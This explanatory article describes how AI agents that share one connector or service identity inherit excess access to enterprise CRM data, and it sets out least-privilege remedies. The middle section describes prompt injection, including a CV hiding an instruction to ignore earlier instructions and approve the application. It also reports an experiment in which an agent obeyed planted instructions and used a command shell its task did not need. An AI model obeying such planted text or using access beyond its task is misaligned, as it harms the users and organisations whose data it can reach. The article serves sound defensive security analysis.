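# How Shared Connectors Spread One AI Agent's Weak Configuration Across an Enterprise

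## What a connector is and whose access it uses

Many companies run several AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call to carry out a task. Each agent usually has its own name, instructions and group of users. But agents that share a connection to a company's data act through one account with one set of permissions, so each of them can open anything that account can open.

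A connector is software through which an agent reads or changes data in another system. Microsoft describes it as "a proxy or a wrapper around an API", where an API is the set of commands that one program offers to others. A connector does nothing useful until somebody gives it a credential. A connection is one configured use of a connector with a particular credential. Microsoft's *Connectors architecture* explains that the company's business platform keeps each connection's credentials in a central store. A company can set up five connections through one connector, or have five agents use the same connection.

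### Five agents on one connection

A hypothetical company keeps its customer records in a customer-relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales and support staff track the people and firms they deal with. Its five agents need the following access for their tasks.

| Agent | Needs to read | Needs to write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Lead ranking | Leads, which hold text that strangers typed | Nothing |
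| Support reply | Cases and contacts | Email |
| Renewal forecast | Accounts and deals | Nothing |
| Commission | Accounts, deals and pay fields | Nothing |
| Data cleaning | Contacts and accounts | Contacts and accounts |

In CRM vocabulary, a lead is a possible customer, often someone who has just filled in a web form. An account is a customer firm, a contact is a person who works there, and a case is a request for help.

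All five agents use one read-write connection, which relies on a single service identity, a non-human account that software uses to sign in to another system. Because this account serves every agent, its permissions have to cover every row of the table. The lead-ranking agent needs only leads, and four of the agents have no reason to change CRM records, but the account they all use can open pay fields and change CRM records.

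Real companies often do something similar. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), citing earlier work, reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that admit any program that presents them. A shared key need not lead to a CRM, so these figures suggest that sharing credentials is common but don't measure this exact arrangement.

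### One request, from question to record and back

Suppose a support clerk asks the support-reply agent why a certain customer complained in March. The clerk has signed in to the chat application, so at this point the agent's software has the clerk's name. The software passes the question and a list of available tools to the language model. The model produces a tool call, which has not yet left the agent. The call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a case search, and the customer to search for.

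The agent's software then sends the call to the connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling external tools through a server. MCP borrows its access rules from OAuth, a standard for letting one application act in another without a password. A standing permission of this kind is called an OAuth grant, and it lists the categories of action it covers, called scopes. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's side is a client acting "on behalf of a resource owner", and the connector is the server that accepts or refuses the request. A separate authorization server issues access tokens, the temporary credentials that the client presents.

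Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, traces such a first contact, in which a desktop assistant fetches a board presentation from a company file store. The assistant sends its request without a token, and the file store rejects the request and returns a pointer to its trusted authorization server. The user signs in there and consents, and the assistant receives a token that works only at that file store. If the assistant later tries to delete a file with a read-only grant, the file store rejects the request and returns an error identifying the missing scope. But the user consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

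If the support-reply agent works like this, the connector receives the call under the clerk's authority. MCP also lets an agent act on its own behalf, and then the connector receives the agent's identity instead.

The clerk's identity can be lost at the next hop, from the connector to the CRM. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must not pass on the token it received from the client, so the connector needs a separate token from the CRM's authorization server. This rule is sensible because otherwise every server along a chain could reuse a credential it was only supposed to check. But the rule doesn't specify whose authority the new token carries. If the connector obtains a token for the clerk, the CRM treats the call as the clerk's. In the five-agent company, the connector instead presents the service identity's credential, and the CRM receives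 neither the clerk's identity nor the agent's.

In Salesforce's widely used CRM, every action runs in the context of some user, so even an unattended program needs a user account to run as, according to the company's *Using the Client Credentials Flow for Easier API Authentication* (2023). In the client credentials flow, a program signs in with its own ID and secret, without anyone taking part. Salesforce (2024) recommends this flow where "the integration always runs as the same integration user". But it rules the flow out for outside agents that connect through its newer Headless 360 service, because all calls would run as one identity and the customer would lose both per-user permissions and the audit trail, according to its *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*.

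Running every agent as its user also has drawbacks. Glean's *Agent identity* points out that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the user's in connected systems. Some agents also have no signed-in user whose access they can use. Salesforce's agents, for example, fall back on a dedicated account for public web chat and email, according to a community answer on Trailhead, the company's learning site. Builders can also let an agent use their own access, known as maker credentials, which Microsoft allows by default in its agent-building tool. A service identity is therefore often a reasonable choice. The problem in the example is that five agents with different needs share the same one.

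### What the CRM checks

Once the call arrives, the CRM compares it with the permissions of the account that made it. Salesforce's *Overview of Data Security* sets these out at three levels, using a recruiting database as its example:

- **Object:** a type of record, such as a job application. An account may be able to view applications but not edit or delete them.
- **Record:** an individual entry. An interviewer can see and edit her own reviews of candidates and not those of other interviewers.
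- **Field:** a single item of data within a record. The salary field of a job can be invisible to interviewers and visible to hiring managers.

An identity's field exposure is the set of fields it can read or change. Its reach is everything it can read, change or trigger. Many security writers call the reach of a compromised identity its blast radius.

OAuth scopes are usually coarser than these permissions. One of the two scopes that Salesforce asks for in a Headless 360 connection grants access to MCP servers without distinguishing between a phone number and a pay field, so the account's own permissions have to provide the finer control. Salesforce therefore advises administrators to list what an agent has to do and grant access only to the objects and fields those tasks require. It warns against reusing a permission set built for a customer service representative, because that would also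 give the agent access to pipeline deals, billing data and internal notes.

That advice depends on each account being used by only one agent. On the shared connection, a request for pay fields passes the CRM's check whether it came from the commission agent or the lead-ranking agent, because both use the same account. The log wouldn't identify the agent either. Salesforce's event monitoring records the client application, authenticated user, object, operation and time, but the application and user would be the same for all five agents.

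Restricting who may use an agent does not fix this. In ServiceNow, a platform for running internal business processes, administrators list the roles that may start each agent. Once the agent is running, what it can do depends on the identity it runs under, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* states that the role lists do not restrict its actions.

The connector returns the case records from the CRM, the agent's software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply for the clerk. The reply can contain anything the service identity can read, including data that the clerk's own account cannot open. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the same effect in an agent that uses a company-wide credential to help software developers. A developer with no access to some source code can get it just by asking the agent.

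### Text that acts as an instruction

The records a connector returns create another risk, because their text goes into the model's prompt and some of it comes from outsiders. In a prompt injection, someone places text in data an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

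David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, without separating them. Training and filtering make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely.

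Goel's small experiment suggests how readily an agent without safeguards can follow planted instructions. He gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, five tools and ran it ten times in each of four situations. When files in a code repository contained planted instructions, the agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs. In another situation, the task required only reading and writing files, but in 40% of runs the agent also used a command shell, which can run almost any program. These rates come from ten runs per situation with one model, so they cannot be applied to a CRM agent. The results do show that an agent may use access it does not need, even when no attacker is involved.

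### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

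The compiler was a deputy that acted for the user but also had authority of its own. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources" and having no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to write to other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and every new file would have required another change to the compiler. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use only that ticket's authority to write the output.

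Hardy notes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Similarly, an administrator who adds pay fields to a shared service identity on the commission agent's behalf also changes what the other four agents can do, although nobody has touched their settings.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses one version of this problem. When a connector uses a single fixed client ID at an outside service, MCP requires it to get the user's consent for each newly registered client, so that an attacker's client cannot use an approval meant for another. This rule protects how tokens are issued, but it does not stop an agent with a valid token from following a bad instruction.

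For that case David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A conventional program can be fixed so that it stops confusing its two authorities, but a language model can't, so the practical course is to limit its privileges. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The lead-ranking agent breaks this rule because it keeps its read-write connection to accounts, deals and pay while it reads web-form text from strangers, who have no right to read the CRM at all.

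### Least privilege and least common mechanism

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and describe it as "the unit of accountability". They call a principal that several individuals may use a protection group. The company's service identity is a protection group whose members are the five agents, so accountability extends only to the group, not to any one agent.

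Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Their principle of least common mechanism holds that designers should minimise the machinery that more than one user shares and that all users depend on. Any such machinery is a possible path for information between users, and it has to satisfy even the most demanding of them. They therefore prefer to put a new function in a library that each user can replace or decline, rather than in a central procedure that everybody must use.

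On the shared connection, the two principles are linked. Even if the company removes every unneeded permission from the service identity, that identity must still be able to read leads, cases, contacts, accounts, deals and pay fields and to write contacts and accounts, because some agent needs each of these. Every agent on the connection therefore has at least these permissions. Five separate service identities would let the company limit each agent to the permissions it needs, but if all five still ran through the same connector software, a fault in that software could affect every agent.

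Another principle in the same paper favors a shared connector. Protection mechanisms should be small and simple enough for people to inspect closely, and one connector is easier to inspect than five. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a warning that the design needs careful review at that point, not as the breaking of an absolute rule.

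## How many agents come to hold the same access

The five agents in the example could have come to share one account in several ways. An administrator might have created a service account for all of them. A sales manager might have built all five and signed each one in as herself, or built one and copied its settings four times. Depending on the route, an administrator, an ordinary employee or an outside developer may set up the access, and an administrator may find it easy or very hard to see which agents have it.

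### The builder's own credentials

A builder can give an agent their own credentials, called maker credentials, without anyone's help, typically by signing in to a connector while adding it to the agent. In a February 2026 post about Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code, Microsoft warned that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions.

Agents can share access this way without any link between them. If a sales manager builds three agents on her credentials, all three can use her access to the CRM, and if her permissions there grow, theirs can too. The agents can also keep that access after she no longer needs it. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) summarises data from Nudge Security, which tracks its customers' use of AI tools. An agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes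 roles, and an OAuth grant lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

Elsayed and Jones (2026) report in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* that agents usually run in their creator's user context. They interviewed ten governance practitioners and other experts at enterprises that are expanding their use of agents. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, imagined a colleague with access to protected health information (PHI) building an agent and sharing it, so that "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent". This could happen without an attacker or a mistake in the agent's code. Access can spread between agents in the same way, when an agent with high clearance passes its output to one with low clearance. Ten interviews cannot establish how often any of this happens, and Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance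 software.

An administrator has trouble seeing these agents in the CRM, because its logs record the sales manager and not her agents. According to Markovic, the agents also run on the software vendor's platform, where security tools on company devices cannot detect them, and the company's identity system has no new account to manage. Administrators can see more in Copilot Studio, where they can search for published agents that use their makers' credentials. They can also restrict that option, and a security scan warns makers who choose it.

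Sources disagree on which credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. In its February post, Microsoft writes that tools default to end-user credentials, so the agent acts with the access of whoever is talking to it. But it also writes that maker credentials are "the default setting of certain tools", which it doesn't name. Microsoft's documentation gives end-user credentials as the default for connectors and flows (automated sequences of steps). By contrast, TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* quotes Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, as saying in June 2026 that the product defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's connection.

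Microsoft's two statements are compatible if a few tools are exceptions, but Maxwell-Stewart describes maker credentials as the general rule. Neither Microsoft nor Maxwell-Stewart breaks the defaults down by type of tool. For connectors and flows, Microsoft's documentation is more specific and probably the better guide. For other tools, the sources still conflict, so an administrator has to check the setting on each one.

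### Service accounts and team connections

A dedicated service account usually gets more scrutiny at the start, because an administrator has to create it and choose its permissions. Some platforms give each agent its own bot or integration account, so the agents don't share one. Agents begin to share an account when someone connects a second agent to one that already works.

Reusing existing access is attractive because it saves time. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Half of the respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining credentials for a typical agent takes at least a day, including 20% who said four to ten days and 7% who said longer. Another 17% said less than a day, and the rest were unsure. Baron suggests that shared accounts and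 inherited permissions become practical shortcuts when proper setup takes this long.

The second agent receives every permission the account has accumulated, including those that administrators added for earlier agents or for different software. The administrator can see the account and its permissions but, as in the five-agent company, cannot tell the agents apart in the CRM's log. It is also not always clear who is responsible for checking. Asked who mainly decides how agents sign in and get access, 28% of the survey's respondents named the security team, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and only 9% the team that manages identities. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

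Teams can create a similar arrangement without an administrator. One member sets up a connection in a project tracker or automation tool and shares it, and colleagues choose it when they build their own agents. If the connection holds that member's OAuth grant or API key, it combines the drawbacks of maker credentials and a shared account, because the access belongs to a person rather than a job and several people's agents use it under that member's name.

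Companies can also acquire agents that none of their employees built. *How Agent Risk Grows in Enterprise Applications You Already Trust* (Nakash, 2026) describes how software vendors add agents to CRM, collaboration and productivity applications a company has already approved. These agents can use permissions the company granted within the application before the agents existed, and they can arrive in a routine update that does not prompt the security team to review those permissions. Nakash co-founded Reco, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but the mechanism is plausible. An approval that was sensible for a CRM with reports and dashboards may be too broad for one that also contains an agent.

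### One sign-in for all of a server's tools

An agent normally signs in to an MCP server as a whole, and MCP has no separate sign-in for each tool. A server in front of the example company's CRM might offer one tool that searches cases, another that updates contacts and a third that reads pay fields. The server's operator decides which tools to offer, and whoever connects a new agent can give it all of them in one step. If the operator adds a tool later, the agents already connected may be able to call it too.

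MCP allows finer control, since a server can require an additional scope for a particular request, as the file store in the earlier example did. But the server's developers have to define such scopes and write the checks, and a server that accepts any valid token for every tool can still follow the protocol. Otsuka and colleagues rate MCP as only a partial answer to the problem of agent identity, because its designers deliberately chose not to address identity. They also note that OAuth does not map scopes to what an agent is able to do. Two companies can therefore both use MCP and give their agents very different degrees of access.

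Platforms differ in what they let an administrator see. Copilot Studio adds MCP servers as connectors, so the IT department can approve or block each server with the same policies it uses for other connectors, but approving a server doesn't determine which of its tools each agent needs.

### Copied settings and abandoned access

Makers also spread access by reusing their work. Microsoft includes this in its list of ten common misconfigurations, which it drew up from agents that it had observed in real organisations. Five of the ten concern access that agents share or leave behind:

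- agents that run on maker credentials
- passwords or API keys pasted into an agent's definition
- MCP tools that nobody maintains or reviews
- agents, actions and connections that have fallen out of use
- agents whose owner has left or whose owner's account is disabled

The other five are agents shared with a whole organisation, agents that anyone can use without signing in, web requests that bypass the platform's safer connectors, email whose recipients the model or an outsider can set, and agents that choose their own steps without written instructions.

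Microsoft says MCP tools become a hidden risk when they are active by default, when somebody copies them from one agent to another, or when they stay active after their original purpose has ended. The new agent gets a copied tool whether or not its task requires it. If the copied settings still point to the first maker's connection, the new agent acts with that maker's access, and its builder may never have considered whose access it is. A pasted API key is worse in one respect, because anyone who copies the text containing it also copies the key, and the company's normal process for storing and replacing secrets doesn't cover it.

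In an example from Microsoft, a member of a support team builds a help-desk agent and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool. The maker then turns off authentication, reasoning that only colleagues will use the agent and that the data belongs to employees anyway. By Microsoft's count, this agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely get an alert when somebody creates one like it.

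Administrators have an inventory of agents built in Copilot Studio that covers all of the company's environments and shows each agent's owner and recent use. They can use it to find many abandoned agents. The inventory is less useful for finding a busy agent that has an attentive owner but also a copied tool it doesn't need, because an administrator can find that only by examining the agent's configuration.

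### What agents inherit from a blueprint

A company can avoid these shared accounts by giving each agent its own identity. Microsoft offers this through Entra Agent ID, part of Entra, its service for managing companies' accounts and sign-ins. But the agents' identities come from a template called a blueprint, which can give them the same permissions.

A developer writes a blueprint for a kind of agent, such as an assistant for new employees. When a company adopts it, Entra creates a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint in the company's tenant (its own directory of accounts). The blueprint principal then creates an agent identity for each working copy of the agent. An agent identity can also have an attached user account, with a mailbox and membership in the company's chat channels.

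Microsoft sets two conditions for an agent identity to inherit a permission:

- The blueprint must list the relevant API as inheritable. The developer controls this list.
- An administrator must grant the permission to the blueprint principal in the company's tenant.

The agents inherit a permission for an API only if the developer lists the API and the administrator grants the permission.

The administrator can grant permissions through static or dynamic consent. In static consent, the administrator approves permissions that the developer declared in advance. In dynamic consent, the software requests a permission that may not be on the declared list. Agents can inherit permissions granted either way, so an administrator who has read the declared list may not have seen every permission the agents will later hold.

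Once both conditions hold, every agent identity the company has created from the blueprint receives the permission, and so does every one it creates later. Microsoft designed inheritance this way to save repeated work. In one of its examples, a company introduces an onboarding agent in several business units, and the administrator approves access to user profiles and tasks once instead of once per unit. This is reasonable when the agents do the same job, and it also makes it less likely that one unit's agent will end up with broader access than the others without anyone noticing.

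The phrase "in future" covers agents that no administrator creates by hand. Compass Security, a security testing firm, examined Entra Agent ID in mid-2026 and found that a blueprint principal can always create new agent identities. The principal's token contained this permission even when neither the administration portal nor Microsoft's programming interface showed it as granted. Each new identity inherits whatever the blueprint passes on.

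According to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, a developer can choose only "All allowed" or "None" for each API in a blueprint. The developer can make this choice separately for delegated scopes, which an agent uses on behalf of a signed-in person, and for application roles, which it uses on its own behalf. Under "All allowed", agents automatically inherit every permission of that type that the blueprint principal holds for the API, including any that an administrator grants later.

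Compass Security and Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describe a third choice, in which the developer lists individual permissions, and the Microsoft document recommends starting with it. Microsoft's newer configuration pages list only the other two settings. If those pages are right, a company can no longer use the blueprint to pass on one permission for an API while holding back another that it has granted to the same blueprint principal.

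Suppose the five-agent company moved its agents to one blueprint and its CRM accepted Entra permissions. If the API was inheritable, granting the blueprint principal access to pay data for the commission agent would also give the lead-ranking agent access. An administrator could avoid this by granting the permission directly to the commission agent's identity, because a direct grant applies only to that identity. Microsoft describes a similar precaution for an agent that performs sensitive administrative work. The agent's developer leaves the API off the inheritable list, so an administrator must make a new decision for each installation.

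Microsoft states that inherited permissions do not appear on an agent identity in the Entra admin center or through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to its cloud services. Entra combines inherited and direct permissions only when it issues a token, so the complete set is visible only in the token at run time. An administrator who opened the lead-ranking agent's entry would not see its access to pay data.

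The administrator can still work out what an agent inherits by comparing the blueprint's inheritable list with the permissions on the blueprint principal. Microsoft's *View and manage agent identity blueprints in your tenant* describes an admin page that shows each blueprint principal's permissions, credentials and owners. Entra's audit logs record the actions of agent identities as those of service principals, the general type of account for software, and Microsoft tells administrators to look up each account's ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent. This is still better than the shared CRM account, because each agent has an ID to look up.

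### One credential for all of a blueprint's agents

Agents from one blueprint also share a way of signing in. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* quotes Microsoft documentation: "agent identities don't have credentials of their own". They use the blueprint's credential, which may be a secret string, a certificate or a trust relationship with another identity system.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how an agent signs in. The software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it will use. Entra returns a temporary token for the blueprint principal. The software then presents this token in place of a password for the agent identity, and Entra returns a second token for the service the agent needs. The second token carries the agent's own permissions and those it inherits.

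Anyone who holds the blueprint's credential can therefore get a token for any agent identity under the blueprint. Giving the commission and lead-ranking agents different permissions limits what each can do with its own token, but it does not protect against someone who holds the credential, because that person can sign in as either agent.

A conventional application has one service principal per tenant, but a blueprint can have many agent identities. Microsoft limits the number to 250 per tenant for other companies' platforms that create identities under their own authority, without a signed-in user. Datadog gives this limit as a general maximum, but it does not apply to Copilot Studio or to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. A blueprint on those platforms can have more than 250 agents, all of which depend on the blueprint's credential.

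Some blueprints also serve several companies. A software supplier can publish a blueprint from its own tenant, and customers can create agent identities from it in theirs. The supplier keeps the credential that the customers' agents use to sign in. A customer's administrator decides which permissions to grant, but has to trust the supplier to protect the credential.

Within a company, control over a blueprint is therefore more important than control over any one agent. Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests to find which roles and permissions let someone change these objects, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners could perform every action tested on it, including adding a credential, and so could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Compass points out that companies sometimes make low-ranking users the owners of powerful conventional applications. If they do the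 same with blueprints, an employee with few permissions of her own could sign in as any of the blueprint's agents.

### How common sharing is

Nudge Security's figures come from software that observes what its customers use, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten, according to Markovic's November 2026 summary. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on two or more, each with its own administration console and permission model. The data cover only Nudge's customers, but they show that many companies have enough agents for sharing to matter. How much sharing occurs is unclear, because Nudge reports that agents "often" use an employee's credentials or a team's connection, but Markovic gives no percentage.

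The Cloud Security Alliance survey asked about it directly. The Alliance received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a company that sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire. Baron reports these answers to a question about how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of respondents |
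|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many respondents chose more than one. The 43% is the share of organisations that use shared accounts for at least some of their agents, not the share of agents that run on them. Those organisations may also use dedicated identities. A workload identity, which identifies a running program, can serve several agents if they run inside the same program, so the first row may include some sharing too.

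A much smaller share of respondents, 11%, chose a shared or generic account when the survey asked how an agent's access is typically determined. More chose predefined rules (25%), the permissions of the person making the request (23%) or the agent's own permissions (18%). The answers to this question add up to slightly less than 100%, which suggests that each respondent could choose only one. Many organisations therefore seem to use shared accounts somewhere, but few seem to use them as their main method. Inherited access is more widespread, with 19% saying that agents often receive access originally meant for a person or another system and 33% saying that they sometimes do.

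Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample of organisations, chance alone could move the 43% by about six percentage points in either direction. Otsuka and colleagues cite a similar figure for shared API keys, though an API key is not the same as an account.

Respondents can also report only the agents they know about. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the identity vendor Strata, just 21% said they keep a real-time inventory of their active agents (Strata, *CSA Survey Report 2026*, 2026). IT departments are most likely to miss agents that employees build on their own credentials, so the 31% for human identities may well be too low.

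## What a shared identity lets each agent read and change

A shared account must have every permission that any of its agents needs, so its access grows whenever someone connects an agent that needs a new one. Administrators tend to add permissions quickly, because an agent without the permissions it needs fails in front of its users. Permissions that no agent uses any more remain until someone removes them, and few people notice them.

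Removing permissions is also harder on a shared account. Suppose the example company retires its commission agent. The administrator has to work out which of that agent's permissions the other four still use, and she can't tell from the CRM's log because it records all five agents as one user. Removing the wrong permission would break a working agent, so she may well leave them all in place.

Security specialists call this privilege creep. Okta's *Privilege creep in NHIs and the principle of least privilege* describes how it happens to non-human identities (NHIs), such as service accounts. A team grants broad access during development to avoid delays, and nobody reduces it once the software runs steadily. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, counts reusing one service account across several applications among its top ten NHI risks, according to The Hacker News'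 *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025).

*Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study by the security vendors Oso and Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers left 96% of their permissions unused. Much of that unused access belonged to people who did nothing in an application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, 96 of every 100 workers were inactive. Active workers left 83% of their permissions unused, which is a better guide to how much unused access an agent would get from an employee who works in the CRM.

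These figures are hard to reconcile. If every worker held the same number of permissions, 4% of workers using 17% of theirs would account for less than 1% of all permissions. Either active workers hold far more permissions than the rest, or the vendors calculated the two figures on different bases. Oso and Cyera also sell products that limit access, and they studied people rather than agents' accounts. Some permissions that looked idle may be needed only once a year. Even so, a figure as high as 83% suggests that people's accounts are a poor template for an agent's.

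### Counting the excess

Let N₁ to N₅ be the sets of fields that the five agents need, and let A be the set of fields that the shared identity can open. All five agents can work only if

A ⊇ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃ ∪ N₄ ∪ N₅

The shared identity's access, A, includes at least everything that any of its agents needs. If agent i needs only Nᵢ, its excess access is the rest of A, which has size |A| − |Nᵢ|.

Suppose the agents need the following numbers of fields. When two agents use the same type of record, the larger set of fields includes every field in the smaller one.

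| Record type | Lead ranking | Support reply | Renewal forecast | Commission | Data cleaning | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 6 | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Cases | – | 6 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Contacts | – | 4 | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| Accounts | – | – | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Deals | – | – | 4 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Pay | – | – | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| **Need** | **6** | **10** | **8** | **7** | **12** | **30** |
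| **Excess** | **24** | **20** | **22** | **23** | **18** | |

The five agents' lists of required fields add up to 43, but 13 are repeats, so the shared identity gives each agent access to 30 distinct fields. The lead-ranking agent needs only 6, so it has access to 24 that it doesn't need, including both pay fields. Even the data-cleaning agent, which needs the most, has access to 18 that it doesn't need.

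Sharing an account gives agents access to no extra fields if they all need the same ones, as when a company runs several copies of one onboarding agent. When agents with different jobs share an account, each can get access to fields it doesn't need.

The excess also grows with each new job. If the company adds a sixth agent that needs ten fields, five of them new, the union rises to 35. The new agent starts with an excess of 25, and each of the other five gains five fields it doesn't need. Retiring an agent doesn't automatically reverse this. If the original company retired its commission agent, it would need only 28 fields, but the account would keep all 30 until somebody removed the two pay fields.

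A count of fields is a rough measure, because the two pay fields probably matter more than most of the other 28. The count also leaves out permission to edit data. If the data-cleaning agent has to edit all 12 of its fields, the account holds 30 read permissions and 12 edit permissions. The lead-ranking agent needs only 6 of these 42, so it has 36 more than it needs. Each field exists in every record of its type, so the damage also depends on how many records the account can open.

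### How Salesforce decides what an agent can see

Salesforce applies its ordinary permissions to the agents that companies build in Agentforce, its agent product. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks*, an agent runs in the context of a user, and that user's permissions determine which data it can open. An administrator therefore has to know who that user is to predict what the agent will return.

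What an agent can read and change depends on its type. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an employee-facing agent runs its actions as the person who typed the request. A service agent, which answers customers through channels such as email and messaging, runs them under its own identity, an assigned agent user. An employee-facing agent therefore can't open a deal for a support clerk who lacks permission to open it. When a customer asks a service agent about the same deal, the agent user's permissions determine whether the agent can open it, whoever the customer is.

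Salesforce then checks the running user's object, field and record permissions. A user can get access to an individual case through the company's default settings, the role hierarchy, a sharing rule or a similar grant.

Two Salesforce permissions override the controls on individual records. "View All Data" lets a user read every record in the company's system, and "Modify All Data" also lets the user edit and delete them. Cyera found that companies had given both permissions to more users than they intended. Most of the organisations it examined gave about 5% of users administrative access, but a few gave it to nearly 30%. An agent that runs as one of these users faces few restrictions.

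A new agent user starts with much less access. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* command creates one with a single profile (a basic bundle of permissions) and three permission sets. The user has no password, so nobody can log in as the agent. But administrators can assign more permission sets later, and if two service agents are configured with the same agent user, both receive the added permissions.

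ServiceNow similarly lets an agent run either as the person who starts it or as a fixed "AI user". It recommends the fixed identity when an agent needs more privileges than that person has. Its role masking control, which limits the roles an agent can use, works only for agents that run as the person who started them, so it doesn't restrict agents with fixed identities, which are the most likely to exceed their users' access.

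### Actions that bypass the user's permissions

An Agentforce agent reads and changes data through actions, and some actions ignore the running user's permissions. Many are flows, which an administrator can build without writing code. Salesforce's *Guide to Determining Flow Running User and Its Execution Context* distinguishes three modes:

| Mode | Object and field permissions | Access to individual records |
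|---|---|---|
| User | Apply | Applies |
| System with sharing | Do not apply | Applies |
| System without sharing | Do not apply | Does not apply |

By default, Salesforce flows that start from the user interface run in user mode, and all others run in system mode without sharing, according to Salesforce's *Security Considerations for Flow Design*. An agent's action can be an autolaunched flow, which starts without a screen. By that rule, the flow would run with access to all records unless its author had chosen a narrower mode. Salesforce recommends setting the mode explicitly and reserving system mode without sharing for special cases with extra checks.

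Flows sometimes need system mode for legitimate reasons. To avoid creating duplicates, for example, a flow may have to search records that the user can't see, and Salesforce suggests putting only that search in a privileged subflow. But a builder can also use system mode to get around a missing permission. If an agent user isn't allowed to change a record, moving the change into a system-mode flow lets it go through, even though the agent user's list of permissions stays the same.

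Actions can also run code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. Salesforce changed how Apex applies permissions by default in summer 2026, according to its *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights*. Under version 67.0 of Salesforce's programming interface, database operations apply the running user's permissions unless the programmer chooses system mode, which ignores object and field permissions. Code on version 66.0 or earlier uses system mode by default. Triggers, which run automatically when a record changes, use system mode in every version.

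Combridge's *17 New Salesforce Flow Features in Winter ‘27* describes a newer safeguard for flows, a setting that makes a flow apply the running user's permissions no matter what calls it. Each flow's author has to select it, so administrators can't assume that older flows use it.

These changes help most when the running user has narrow permissions. Salesforce notes that the new Apex defaults may make no difference for an integration user with broad access. On the five-agent connection, the lead-ranking agent could still read pay fields even if the code enforced the shared identity's permissions. System mode can also return fields that the shared identity can't open, so an agent's actual access can exceed A.

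A well-designed action can also expose less than the identity's permissions allow. Salesforce gives the example of a service agent that looks up orders. The customer proves her identity, typically with a one-time password sent to her email address, and Salesforce stores her ID in a variable that she can't set. The flow finds her contact record, collects only the orders linked to it and returns the one whose number she gave. The agent user may be able to read every order, but this action returns only hers. If a builder adds another order search without the same check, the agent can still return other customers' orders through that search.

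### The same data for everyone who asks

When an agent uses one fixed account for all its users, they all get the same access through it. In *Copilot Agent with Salesforce*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, GBDEV2210 (2025) described building an agent in Copilot Studio to help colleagues find leads and sales opportunities in a Salesforce sandbox, a separate environment for testing. The agent worked, but because it connected through a service account with administrator privileges, anyone who chatted with it could retrieve all the Salesforce data, regardless of their own permissions there.

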